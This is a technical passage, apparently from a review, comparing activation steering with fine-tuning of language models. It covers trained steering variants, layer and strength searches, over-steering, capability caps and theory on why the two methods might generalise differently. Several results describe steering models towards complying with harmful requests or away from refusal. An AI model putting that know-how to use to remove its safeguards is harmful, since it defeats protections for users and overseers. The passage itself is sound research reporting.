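Here d is a fixed steering vector of length one, not the width. Each layer has its own learned vector c and learned number c₀. The dot product c·h gives each token its own steering strength, which can be large, small or negative. If c is zero, every token gets strength c₀, as in ordinary steering. Training uses the same likelihood loss as before.

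CLAS is closely related to DiReFT, a simpler variant of LoReFT that computes h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b). At rank 1 this becomes h + (w₁·h + b)w₂, which is the CLAS formula with a learned direction w₂ in place of d. Comparing CLAS with rank-1 DiReFT therefore shows the effect of taking the direction from labelled prompts instead of learning it by gradient descent. The table gives the number of trained values for several methods at a width of 4,096.

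| Method | Change to the vector | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned steering vector | v | 4,096 |
| CLAS | (c·h + c₀)d | 4,097 |
| DiReFT, rank 1 | (w₁·h + b)w₂ | 8,193 |
| LoReFT, rank 8 | Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 65,544 |
| LoRA, rank 8, one square matrix | BAz | 65,536 |
| Full fine-tuning, one square matrix | any linear change | 16,777,216 |

Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks, including positive sentiment, step-by-step arithmetic, translation, writing code in C++, refusing toxic requests and complying with harmful ones. The prompts did not mention the desired behaviour. Each method had 10 prompts with full answers to train on, and the two steering methods also used 50 to 200 prompts with a simple label to compute the direction. LoRA, DiReFT and CLAS all used rank 1 and acted in every layer and at every token. The table shows average accuracy on 50 new prompts per task, excluding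 compliance with harmful requests.

| Model | Fixed-strength steering | DiReFT | LoRA | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 73.7 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 84.9 | 77.9 | 88.4 |

On the omitted task, LoRA and DiReFT had 0 to 2 per cent accuracy, while CLAS had 65 to 88 per cent. Letting the steering strength vary instead of fixing it made little difference for sentiment or ornate vocabulary, but it raised accuracy on step-by-step arithmetic from 42 to 76 per cent.

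CLAS's lead over fine-tuning depends on how scarce the examples are. With 100 full answers instead of 10, and all 11 tasks included, CLAS led LoRA and DiReFT by less than one point on Qwen. On the 70B Llama, it led LoRA by about one point and DiReFT by 11. It trailed both by 4 to 7 points on the two smaller Llamas. With 450 answers, it led on every model except the smallest. The LoRA baseline was also modest, since it changed only one matrix per layer. Raising its rank to 4 brought its Qwen score to 84.2, close to that of CLAS, but lowered its score on Llama 3.1 8B.

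As a control, Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering direction with a random one and trained the strength as before. Qwen then averaged 72.4 per cent accuracy over all 11 tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent with the proper direction. A random direction with a fixed strength gave 32.0 per cent, about the same as no steering. Much of the benefit can therefore come from training the strength, even when the direction represents nothing in particular. This weakens any argument that CLAS works because it uses a concept the model already has, although the proper direction clearly helps.

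All the test prompts came from the same sources as the training data, so the comparison does not measure transfer. The researchers also measured each edit's effect on other tasks. After training for compliance with harmful requests, LoRA lost an average of 45 to 67 points across the 11 tasks, depending on the model, while CLAS lost 1 to 19. After training for refusal of toxic requests, however, CLAS lost 4 to 30 points, more than fixed-strength steering on three of the four models. So although CLAS can vary the steering strength with the input, it does not necessarily reduce it to zero where the edit is unwanted.

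### Training on questions without answers

All the edits so far need example answers. In *Model Whisper*, Kang, Shi and Chen (2025) instead train what they call test-time steering vectors on the test questions alone. They place 20 learned vectors before the vectors of the input tokens and change nothing else in the model. The edit is therefore more like a learned prompt than an addition at a middle layer, but Kang and colleagues show that its effect in the first attention layer resembles steering. Ignoring token positions, prepending a single vector p changes a token's output t from that layer to (1 − a)t + ab, where b depends only on p, and a is the share of attention that the token gives to p. Each token's output moves towards the same point, b, by an amount that depends on the token.

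The training signal is the model's own uncertainty. At each step of a generated answer, the program computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Gradient descent adjusts the 20 vectors to reduce the average entropy. The assumption is that a model is more confident when it is using the right abilities, but confidence is no guarantee, because a model can also become certain of a wrong answer.

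On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 51.0 to 74.4 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 50.6 to 49.4 per cent, and the average gain over four mathematics datasets was only 0.4 points. The method's effect evidently depends on what the model can already do, or on how easily its behaviour changes.

Kang and colleagues also tested the Qwen model on one dataset with vectors trained on another. Vectors from MATH500 raised accuracy on AMC23, another set of competition problems, from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent, while vectors trained on AMC23 itself reached 65.0. On Minerva Math, which has university-level problems, vectors from MATH500 raised accuracy from 12.9 to 26.5 per cent, more than the 22.8 reached with vectors trained on Minerva Math. All the transferred vectors they tested improved on the unmodified model. These scores are easier to interpret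 than those from vectors trained and tested on the same dataset, because training had not used the test questions.

The shift was mild, though. All four datasets consist of mathematics problems, and a general habit such as working through every step or finishing with a clearly marked answer would help on all of them. The transfer experiment also did not include a fine-tuned model. Kang and colleagues compared their vectors with full fine-tuning on the same entropy loss only within datasets, where the average gains on Qwen were 17.2 points for the vectors and 14.1 for fine-tuning.

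### Which choices help an edit transfer

Researchers often credit the small number of trained parameters. An edit with few parameters should be less able to learn incidental details of the training examples, as in the LoReFT example with lettered questions. One of the more direct tests is *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025). They trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. They used GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems, and tested each trained model on both. The table shows the accuracy of the learned vectors minus that of full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

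| Model | GSM8K to GSM8K | MATH to GSM8K | MATH to MATH | GSM8K to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −5.1 | +1.0 | +6.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | −6.6 | −6.2 | −5.2 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.1 | −6.9 | −5.3 | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 | +1.9 |

If low capacity helps transfer, the vectors should do better relative to full fine-tuning when the training problems come from the other dataset. On the MATH test, they did so for all four models, most clearly for Llama 3.1 8B. On the GSM8K test, they did so for two models and did slightly worse for the other two. These results give the idea some support, but rank-4 LoRA, which has more parameters than the vectors, transferred better than they did in seven of the eight cases and better than full fine-tuning in six. The best capacity in this experiment was small but not minimal. Sinii and colleagues tried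 only a narrow range of training settings, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

Parameter count alone is also a poor guide to what a small edit can achieve, which depends heavily on where the edit acts. Vakada and colleagues trained 100,352 bias parameters in Qwen2.5 7B and compared them with a LoRA adapter of the same size. They used reinforcement learning without reference answers, treating the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. The biases reached 76.7 per cent on MATH500, against 69.3 per cent for the adapter and 73.9 per cent for a LoRA adapter with 50 times as many parameters. Biases of the same size also trained better in some layers than in others.

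In the same experiments, Vakada and colleagues trained and tested on the same 500 problems. Supplying the true answers during training raised the accuracy of full fine-tuning from 77.0 to 87.9 per cent but lowered that of the biases from 76.7 to 75.5. This may be because full fine-tuning can memorise individual answers in a way that a few biases cannot, though the researchers did not test this. The biases trained without answers raised accuracy on 4,500 other problems from 46.3 to 70.9 per cent, but those problems came from the same benchmark, and there is no matching figure for LoRA or full fine-tuning.

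The choice of loss has had a narrower test. A likelihood loss raises the probability of the desired reply and ignores all others. A preference loss compares two replies to the same prompt. In the version by Wu and colleagues, y⁺ is a reply with the concept, y⁻ is an ordinary reply, and training increases

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) log P(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) log P(y⁻ | x)

while the vector is active. Dividing by the lengths |y⁺| and |y⁻| stops long replies from dominating, and β gives extra weight to a desired reply that the original model finds unlikely. The full loss has a second part that projects the direction out and rewards a preference for the ordinary reply. Since the two replies answer the same instruction, the comparison could cancel some of what they share, much as subtraction does for a contrast pair. That explanation is conjecture, and Wu and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand why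 their loss works better.

The preference loss raised the average score of a single vector from 0.65 to 0.72 on ordinary new instructions for Gemma 2. Another preference loss, BiPO, scored only 0.19, so comparing replies does not guarantee a good vector. Wu and colleagues also used their vectors in reverse, to stop a model from following certain rules while users wrote prompts designed to make it follow them. The training data contained no such attacks, so this is a shift in prompt wording. The preference-trained vectors did better than the likelihood-trained ones in five of six settings, for example by 0.87 to 0.73 on Gemma 3 12B. The test did not include LoRA or full fine-tuning.

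Freezing the weights may help in itself, but this remains conjecture. Kang and colleagues report that full fine-tuning on the entropy loss can get worse late in training while their vectors stay stable, and they credit the frozen weights. But their vectors also have far fewer parameters and act at a different place in the model, and either could explain the difference. A learned vector can also be identical to a bias term, so "frozen" sometimes means only that the developer stores the trained numbers separately from the original weights. A cleaner test would train activation edits and weight edits with the same loss, examples and number of parameters, then compare them on inputs that differ from the training examples in a specified way.

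## Choosing the layer and the strength

A developer with a steering vector still has to choose which layer to add it to and how strong to make it. A good vector may do almost nothing at the wrong layer, and at too high a strength it ruins the text. With 32 layers and nine candidate strengths, there are 288 combinations, and testing each one on the target behaviour and on unrelated abilities would be slow. Choosing the layer first and then the strength reduces the work.

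### The search

Panickssery and colleagues added each behaviour's vector at every layer in turn, with strengths of −1 and 1, and measured the size of the effect. They then tried a range of strengths at the best layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the effect peaked around layer 13 for all seven behaviours. In the 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. They chose the layers using the same held-out questions they used to test steering, which can slightly inflate the reported effects.

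Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, keeps the two stages but separates choosing from testing:

1. Divide the questions for each behaviour into three parts. For sycophancy, 900 questions go into the vector, 300 are for validation and 300 are for the final test.
2. Add the vector at every layer with strengths −1 and 1, and find the layer where the two differ most on the validation questions.
3. Try nine strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers centred on that one. Keep the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions.
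4. At that layer, measure how each strength affects the behaviour and some unrelated abilities. Keep the strength that changes the behaviour most without lowering the abilities by more than a set limit.
5. Freeze both choices and run the final test.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in sweeping across layers at one fixed strength. Activations in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, so the best strength may differ between layers. Raj therefore also reports the relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. A vector of length 8 has a relative strength of 0.2 at a layer where the activations average 40 in length, but only 0.05 where they average 160.

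### Why middle layers usually win

The usual explanation is that early layers do not yet represent what the text means, and late layers have already converted that meaning into a choice of words. Panickssery and colleagues found some support for this when they plotted the activations for their contrast pairs. Activations for answers with and without the behaviour began to separate about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10.

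They also added the layer-13 vector at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information. The residual stream also grows from layer to layer, which weakens the effect of a fixed-length vector at later layers, but gradual growth would not easily explain such a sudden drop.

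"Middle" is only a rough guide, because the best layer varies between models. Raj's search selected layers between 35 and 52 per cent of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, but between 63 and 70 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which tests a different variant of steering, reports that the best layer for refusal was layer 8 in a Mistral model, 10 in a Llama model and 20 in a Qwen model.

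The best layer also varies between inputs. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found that the best layer for a single question in Llama 2 7B Chat was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer. Using each question's best layer made steering 55 per cent more effective. That figure is an upper limit, because it requires knowing the best layer in advance. They also trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt, and it outperformed a fixed layer, including on out-of-distribution inputs.

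*TopoSteer* (2026) avoids the sweep. It scores each layer by the geometry of the differences between contrast pairs, using activations the developer has already recorded to compute the vector.

### What over-steering looks like

Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with strengths from 1 to 20 in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (cited earlier as *What Can We Actually Steer?*). As the strength rose, the model expressed most traits more clearly at first, then less clearly. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, almost to zero at the highest strengths. Steered replies were often only about the trait and did not address the user's question. The best strength was also hard to predict. Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the two groups of activations had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how strongly the steered model expressed the trait.

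Repetition is another common sign. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect on toxicity, fear and sadness levelled off as strength rose, while repetition and perplexity worsened sharply. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, so garbled text usually scores high. Replies can also become much longer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method's replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

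A score for the target behaviour may not show any of this. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, used a difference-in-means vector to make Falcon-7B less toxic. The toxicity score fell from 0.255 to 0.076, but perplexity rose from 15 to 76. Part of the fall in toxicity may therefore reflect less coherent text, which is rarely offensive.

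Developers therefore test unrelated abilities too. Panickssery and colleagues took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They reduced each question to two options and recorded the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the correct one. This was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with vectors at layer 14 and strengths of −1 and 1. They concluded that steering had no significant effect.

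The unsteered model scored 0.63, only 0.13 above the 0.50 expected from guessing between two options. Subtracting the sycophancy vector, as a developer would to reduce flattery, lowered the score to 0.58, removing more than a third of that margin.

Benchmark scores can also stay steady while the writing becomes incoherent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that losses of coherence did not follow from losses of knowledge or fluency, so someone has to read or grade full replies as well.

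### Why a large vector breaks the output

Steering too strongly can remove most of the difference between prompts, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before it computes its scores for the next token. Suppose two prompts give the activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles. Adding a steering vector of (100, 0) turns them into (103, 4) and (96, 3). Rescaled to length one, these are about (1.00, 0.04) and (1.00, 0.03), so the two prompts get nearly the same scores.

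Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this happens in any transformer of the standard design. Later layers also rescale their inputs, so their updates stay limited however long the added vector is, and they cannot undo the effect. As the strength grows, the scores depend less on the prompt and finally only on the vector. With a sycophancy vector at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable". A model that favours the same few words whatever the prompt will produce repetitive text that does not answer the question.

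At low strengths the damage is small but not zero. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, they show that the average prediction loss rises by about

½Vα²,

where V depends on the vector and the data. There is no term in α alone because training has already brought the loss to its minimum, where a small step in any direction costs little. Halving a low strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. Tests on eleven real models showed the same U-shaped curve near zero, and the loss levelled off at high strengths.

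In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that the activations from ordinary text occupy a limited region, and that later layers handle activations reliably only inside or near it. A long enough step in almost any direction leaves the region. They support this hypothesis by fitting curves to the effects of different strengths.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) tests the hypothesis more directly. It trains a second model on natural activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards the natural range. Replies then express the target concept just as strongly and lose less fluency, as the hypothesis predicts.

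Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they multiplied LoRA updates and other weight changes by an adjustable factor, so too large a factor damages fine-tuned models too. If a comparison runs steering at a high strength and fine-tuning at a moderate one, or the reverse, differences in the results may be due more to the settings than to the methods.

### Steering under a cap on capability loss

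Raj applied the five-step search to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and the seven behaviours studied by Panickssery and colleagues. Testing two directions for each behaviour gave 56 cases. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the cap on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

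If no strength was both useful and acceptable, the search left the model unsteered. Otherwise, Raj tested the chosen setting on new questions and kept it if its effect on the behaviour was clearly above zero and all three benchmarks again stayed within the cap.

| Cap on accuracy loss | Cases steered, of 56 | Settings that survived | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
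| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Under the strictest cap, the effect on behaviour persisted in 23 of the 24 steered cases, but only 9 passed the benchmarks. Raj points out that some of those failures may be due to small samples. If steering changes 4 per cent of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy stays the same. But the confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about one percentage point below zero, so the setting only just passes or only just fails.

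Across 109 distinct settings, the effects on behaviour in validation and test had a rank correlation of 0.945, and their averages were almost identical (0.125 and 0.124 on a probability scale from 0 to 1). Choosing a layer and a strength on a few hundred questions evidently causes little overfitting. But the test questions came from the same datasets as the validation questions, so the correlation doesn't show whether the effects would hold on out-of-distribution inputs.

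Abilities outside the cap fared worse. With the settings chosen under the 3-point cap, accuracy on GSM8K, the school word problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent. Each GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Still, the average is a warning against relying on multiple-choice benchmarks. A word problem requires a long written solution, and steering acts on every token of it. (SteerScope, the test suite by Yang and colleagues, examines side effects across a range of steering methods.)

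Raj also kept the chosen layers and strengths fixed and tested them on several distribution shifts. For sycophancy, Raj built vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. In the nine conditions with a clear effect on the original topic, the median share of that effect retained on the new topic was 46.5 per cent. In free-text replies, sycophancy rose and fell as intended, but hallucination increased slightly whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. A strength that works on multiple-choice questions may therefore need to be checked again in conversation.

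### Letting the input set the strength

CLAS learns from example answers how strongly to steer each token. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, instead calculate a strength for each token and layer. They record activations from prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour, and measure how far each one lies from their average, adjusting for how much the activations vary in each direction. They then use the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within the distance that covers 95 per cent of the recorded activations.

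In one dimension, suppose the examples average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so that 95 per cent of them lie between about 6.1 and 13.9. An activation of 4 can increase by 9.9 before it passes the top of this range, while an activation of 12 can increase by only 1.9. In many dimensions, a step along the steering vector may never enter the range, and the method then moves the activation to the nearest point it can reach.

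On three free-text tasks, the adaptive method corrected an average of 43 to 64 per cent of the replies that had lacked the target behaviour, depending on the model. Steering with a fixed strength of 1 corrected 26 to 41 per cent, with slightly lower perplexity. Part of the gain may come from stronger steering, because on Gemma 2 2B the adaptive strength averaged 0.12 to 0.33 across layers and tokens, against 0.08 for the fixed method.

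This limit prevents over-steering but does not weaken steering on unfamiliar prompts. In the one-dimensional example, a very unusual activation of −20 would move by 33.9, further than any ordinary activation.

Dalili and colleagues address unfamiliar prompts with a support gate, which multiplies the steering strength by a number g between 0 and 1. At the last token of the prompt, the program measures how close the activation lies to the examples behind the intervention. It then finds r, the share of familiar reference prompts that lie closer to the examples than this one does, and sets

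g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.7, a prompt gets full steering if r is at most 0.7, half if r is 0.85, and none if every reference prompt lies closer. The same g applies to the whole reply.

They built steering interventions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B. The TruthfulQA score below combines truthfulness and informativeness, and the other two columns show accuracy. For the difference in means, they used a simpler gate based on distance to nearby examples.

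| Intervention | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Difference in means | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| Difference in means, simpler gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| Optimal-bridge steering | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| Optimal-bridge steering, support gate (p = 0.8) | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

By steering less, the gates restored almost all of the model's performance on mathematics and general knowledge, while slightly lowering its TruthfulQA score. With p = 0.7, the average g was 0.85 on TruthfulQA, 0.07 on GSM8K and zero on MMLU, so on MMLU the researchers were in effect testing the original model. The gate may have responded partly to format, because the GSM8K and MMLU prompts included worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts did not.

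A gate should switch off when an unfamiliar prompt needs no steering, as with a word problem, but not when the behaviour still matters. For example, a gate calibrated on political questions might leave a conversation about crystals unsteered, and the model would keep flattering the user. On two other sets of factual questions, where greater truthfulness could still help, the average g was only 0.50 and 0.31.

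A gated method can therefore look safe out of distribution even if it doesn't have its intended effect there. Evaluations need to score separately how well the model retains the target behaviour and how well it preserves other abilities. A developer could also multiply a LoRA update by the same g, so a fair comparison would gate both methods or neither.

### Settings to record

Someone who wants to repeat a steering experiment needs:

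- the exact model version and prompt template;
- the contrast pairs, and the token at which the program read the activations;
- the layer, whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, and whether the edit comes before or after that layer;
- the vector's length and any rescaling;
- the strength and its sign, with the length of the added vector relative to the average activation;
- the tokens that receive the vector;
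- every layer and strength tried, and the data used to choose between them;
- the ability tests, any cap on losses, and the scores without steering;
- the text-generation settings, including any penalty on repeated words, which can hide over-steering;
- for a gate, its formula, its reference prompts and its average value on each test set.

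## Why the two methods might generalise differently

There are two arguments that steering should generalise to unfamiliar inputs better than fine-tuning. The first is that fine-tuning damages features the model learned in pretraining. The second is that the model learns almost nothing more from fine-tuning on an example once it answers that example confidently, whereas a difference of activations still contains information. Both arguments are partly right, but they distinguish the two methods less clearly than they first seem to. Mathematical results and experiments also show that fine-tuning and steering can make nearly the same change to a model.

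### Feature distortion

The argument about damaged features comes from research on image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Both add a new final layer, the head, which turns the network's features into an answer. Linear probing trains only the head, while fine-tuning trains all the layers together. Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, but it is not steering because it does not edit activations.

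They analyse a linear network that predicts v·(Bx), where the matrix B turns an input x into features and v is the head. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each row of B by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If a direction u is at right angles to all of those inputs, Bu does not change. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that the training data cover, but the same head has to work with both the changed and unchanged features.

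A network with one feature can show the effect. Suppose the right answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced the ideal feature b = (1, 1). The network predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), the head v starts at 0, and every training input has x₂ = 0. Linear probing raises v to 1, which is right for all inputs. Fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, it ends at v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272, with b₂ still at 1. The fine-tuned network is correct when x₂ = 0, but for (0, 1) it predicts 0.786 instead of 1.

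Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks whose training inputs leave many directions uncovered. If the pretrained features are good and the head starts far from its ideal value, the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning stays above a fixed positive level throughout training, so stopping early does not solve the problem. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. In distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error because it can repair flaws in the features that linear probing leaves in place.

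They then tested real image classifiers on images unlike the training data. For example, one network trained on sketches had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings. The table shows average accuracy on six in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution test sets.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

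Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets, and the other two closely resemble the training data. Even when the researchers used out-of-distribution data to decide when to stop training, fine-tuning reached only 61.3 per cent accuracy, against 67.1 for linear probing. The quality of the pretrained features mattered, as the theory predicts. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning won by 71 to 66 per cent on one of the out-of-distribution sets.

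Measurements of the features support the explanation less strongly. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small compared with the linear example, where the uncovered feature did not move at all.

### Does this apply to language models?

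These experiments predate today's language models, for which an important assumption of the theorem usually fails. In the linear network, the features shift because the head starts at a random or zero value, far from its final value. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model normally keeps its existing output matrix, so there is no untrained head. Kumar and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning causes no out-of-distribution error if the features are ideal and linear probing has already fitted the head.

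*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) describes two other ways researchers have found to limit the damage. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones can improve out-of-distribution accuracy, and fine-tuning with the pretraining objective preserves features better. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model already keeps much of the pretraining objective, since it also trains the model to predict the next token.

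Features in language models can also survive further training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a base model's activations still work on distilled models, which have learned from another model's outputs. But according to *LP-SFT* (2026), fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities outside the training data and suppress alternative answers that were plausible under the original model. The paper proposes a different training loss, which improved overall results on three base models. If changing the loss helps, some of the damage can be avoided while still changing the weights.

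One part of the distortion argument does apply to any network. Suppose a layer computes Wz + b. For training example i, let zᵢ be the activation entering the layer and gᵢ the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by −η Σ gᵢzᵢᵀ and b by −η Σ gᵢ. For a new input with activation z, the change in W shifts the layer's output by

−η Σ gᵢ(zᵢ·z),

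while the change in b shifts it by

−η Σ gᵢ.

The weight change has a large effect when z resembles the training activations and no effect when z is at right angles to all of them. The bias change, which is equivalent to a steering vector, has the same effect on every input. (Most developers use optimisers that rescale the gradient entry by entry, so in practice the relation is only approximate.)

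A steering vector's effect should therefore be less likely to weaken on unfamiliar inputs than a weight change's effect. This helps if the behaviour should apply everywhere, as with avoiding flattery, but not if it should apply only to inputs like the training examples. The difference may be small in practice. If the activations at a layer share a large common component, zᵢ·z is positive for almost every input, and the weight change acts much like a constant vector.

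### Saturated gradients

The argument about confident answers follows from the gradient of the softmax. Suppose a model chooses between the letters A and B, and training raises the probability p of A by minimising −log p. The gradient of this loss is p − 1 with respect to A's score and 1 − p with respect to B's. These are −0.2 and 0.2 at p = 0.8, but −0.001 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, which is 200 times smaller. The gradient for each weight is proportional to these numbers, so once the model is this confident, further training on the example changes almost nothing.

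The difference between two activations contains no such factor. For Harjit's question, the program fills in both letters itself, so the two activations may be far apart even if the model would choose the sycophantic letter only once in a thousand attempts. This calculation is the basis for Turner's claim that fine-tuning gains nothing more from a question once the model is certain of the answer.

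But the gradient vanishes because of the choice of loss, and a developer can choose a different loss, for example by minimising −log(p/(1 − p)). With two letters, this is the score of B minus the score of A, so the gradients are −1 and 1 at every probability. This is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary gradient by 5 at p = 0.8 and by 1,000 at p = 0.999. This loss has no minimum, though, so the developer has to decide when to stop training, much as someone who steers has to choose a strength.

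A preference loss is the more usual choice. In a widely used version, direct preference optimisation, training minimises

−log σ(β(Δ − Δ₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the other answer, Δ₀ is the same difference in the original model, and β is a positive constant. At the start of training Δ equals Δ₀, so the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ is −β/2, whether the original model gave the preferred answer a probability of 0.8 or 0.999. The gradient shrinks only once training has raised Δ some way above Δ₀.

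Wu and colleagues point out that the preference loss they designed for steering vectors can also train LoRA and LoReFT edits. A researcher can therefore hold the loss fixed and vary only the kind of edit.

Saturation also affects steering vectors trained with the likelihood loss, because their gradient contains the same factor, p − 1. So the contrast is between averaging activations and training with this loss, whether the training adjusts the model's weights or a steering vector.

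How quickly fine-tuning saturates also depends on the examples. One that ends in a single letter can saturate quickly, whereas a written reply has many tokens, some of which the model will still predict poorly. Saturation may mean only that fine-tuning needs more examples to reach the same result. The activation difference remains large when the gradient has vanished, but some of it may represent the letter rather than the sycophancy.

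### The same block under both edits

If steering and fine-tuning were deeply different, it should be hard to reproduce one with the other. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares small changes of both kinds in a single gated MLP, the type used in most current language models. The MLP receives an activation h and computes

m = φ(Gh) ⊙ (Uh), y = Dm,

where G, U and D are weight matrices, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

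Steering the input adds Δh to h, so Gh changes by GΔh and Uh by UΔh. The product rule then gives, for a small change,

Δy ≈ D[φ′(Gh) ⊙ (Uh) ⊙ (GΔh) + φ(Gh) ⊙ (UΔh)].

Fine-tuning leaves h alone and changes the matrices by ΔG, ΔU and ΔD. Now Gh changes by (ΔG)h and Uh by (ΔU)h, which gives

Δy ≈ D[φ′(Gh) ⊙ (Uh) ⊙ ((ΔG)h) + φ(Gh) ⊙ ((ΔU)h)] + (ΔD)m.

The two results have the same form except for the last term, (ΔD)m, which comes from changing the output matrix. Steering the input does not produce this term, but an edit applied after the MLP can add it directly.

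The two edits have the same form but are not interchangeable. To reproduce a weight change by steering the input, a single Δh would have to satisfy both GΔh = (ΔG)h and UΔh = (ΔU)h, which are usually too many equations for one vector to satisfy. The closest Δh also depends on h.

In an MLP with one hidden unit, all three weights equal to 1, and φ(t) = t for positive t, the output is y = h² for positive h. At h = 2, steering that adds 0.1 to the input and fine-tuning that increases G and U by 5 per cent both raise y from 4 to 4.41. At h = 4, steering gives 16.81 and fine-tuning gives 17.64. A constant vector and a weight change can therefore have the same effect on the training inputs but different effects on others.

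The paper recommends editing the residual stream after the whole block, where it includes the contributions of both attention and the MLP. The linear form of the edit adds W₂W₁h, a low-rank function of the activation h, at every layer. On four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the edit's average accuracy over six benchmarks differed from that of full fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, with at most 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters.

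| Method | Trained parameters, share of model | Average accuracy relative to full fine-tuning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Edit after each block | 0.02–0.04% | within 0.2–0.9 |
| ReFT | about the same | −10.9 to −2.8 |
| LoRA | 0.26–0.45% | −2.2 to +0.8 |
| One constant vector per layer | 0.001–0.003% | −4.7 to −1.7 |

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on the two smallest models and slightly better on the other two. These are in-distribution results, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not study distribution shift comprehensively. They also warn that the equivalence may not hold for large changes.

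### What each edit can express

Some changes are possible with only one of the methods, and others require both. An MLP adds its output F(x) to its input x. Fine-tuning the MLP's output matrix alters F(x) but not the copy of x that bypasses the MLP. Steering with a linear edit after the block acts on the sum x + F(x), so it cannot easily treat x and F(x) differently.

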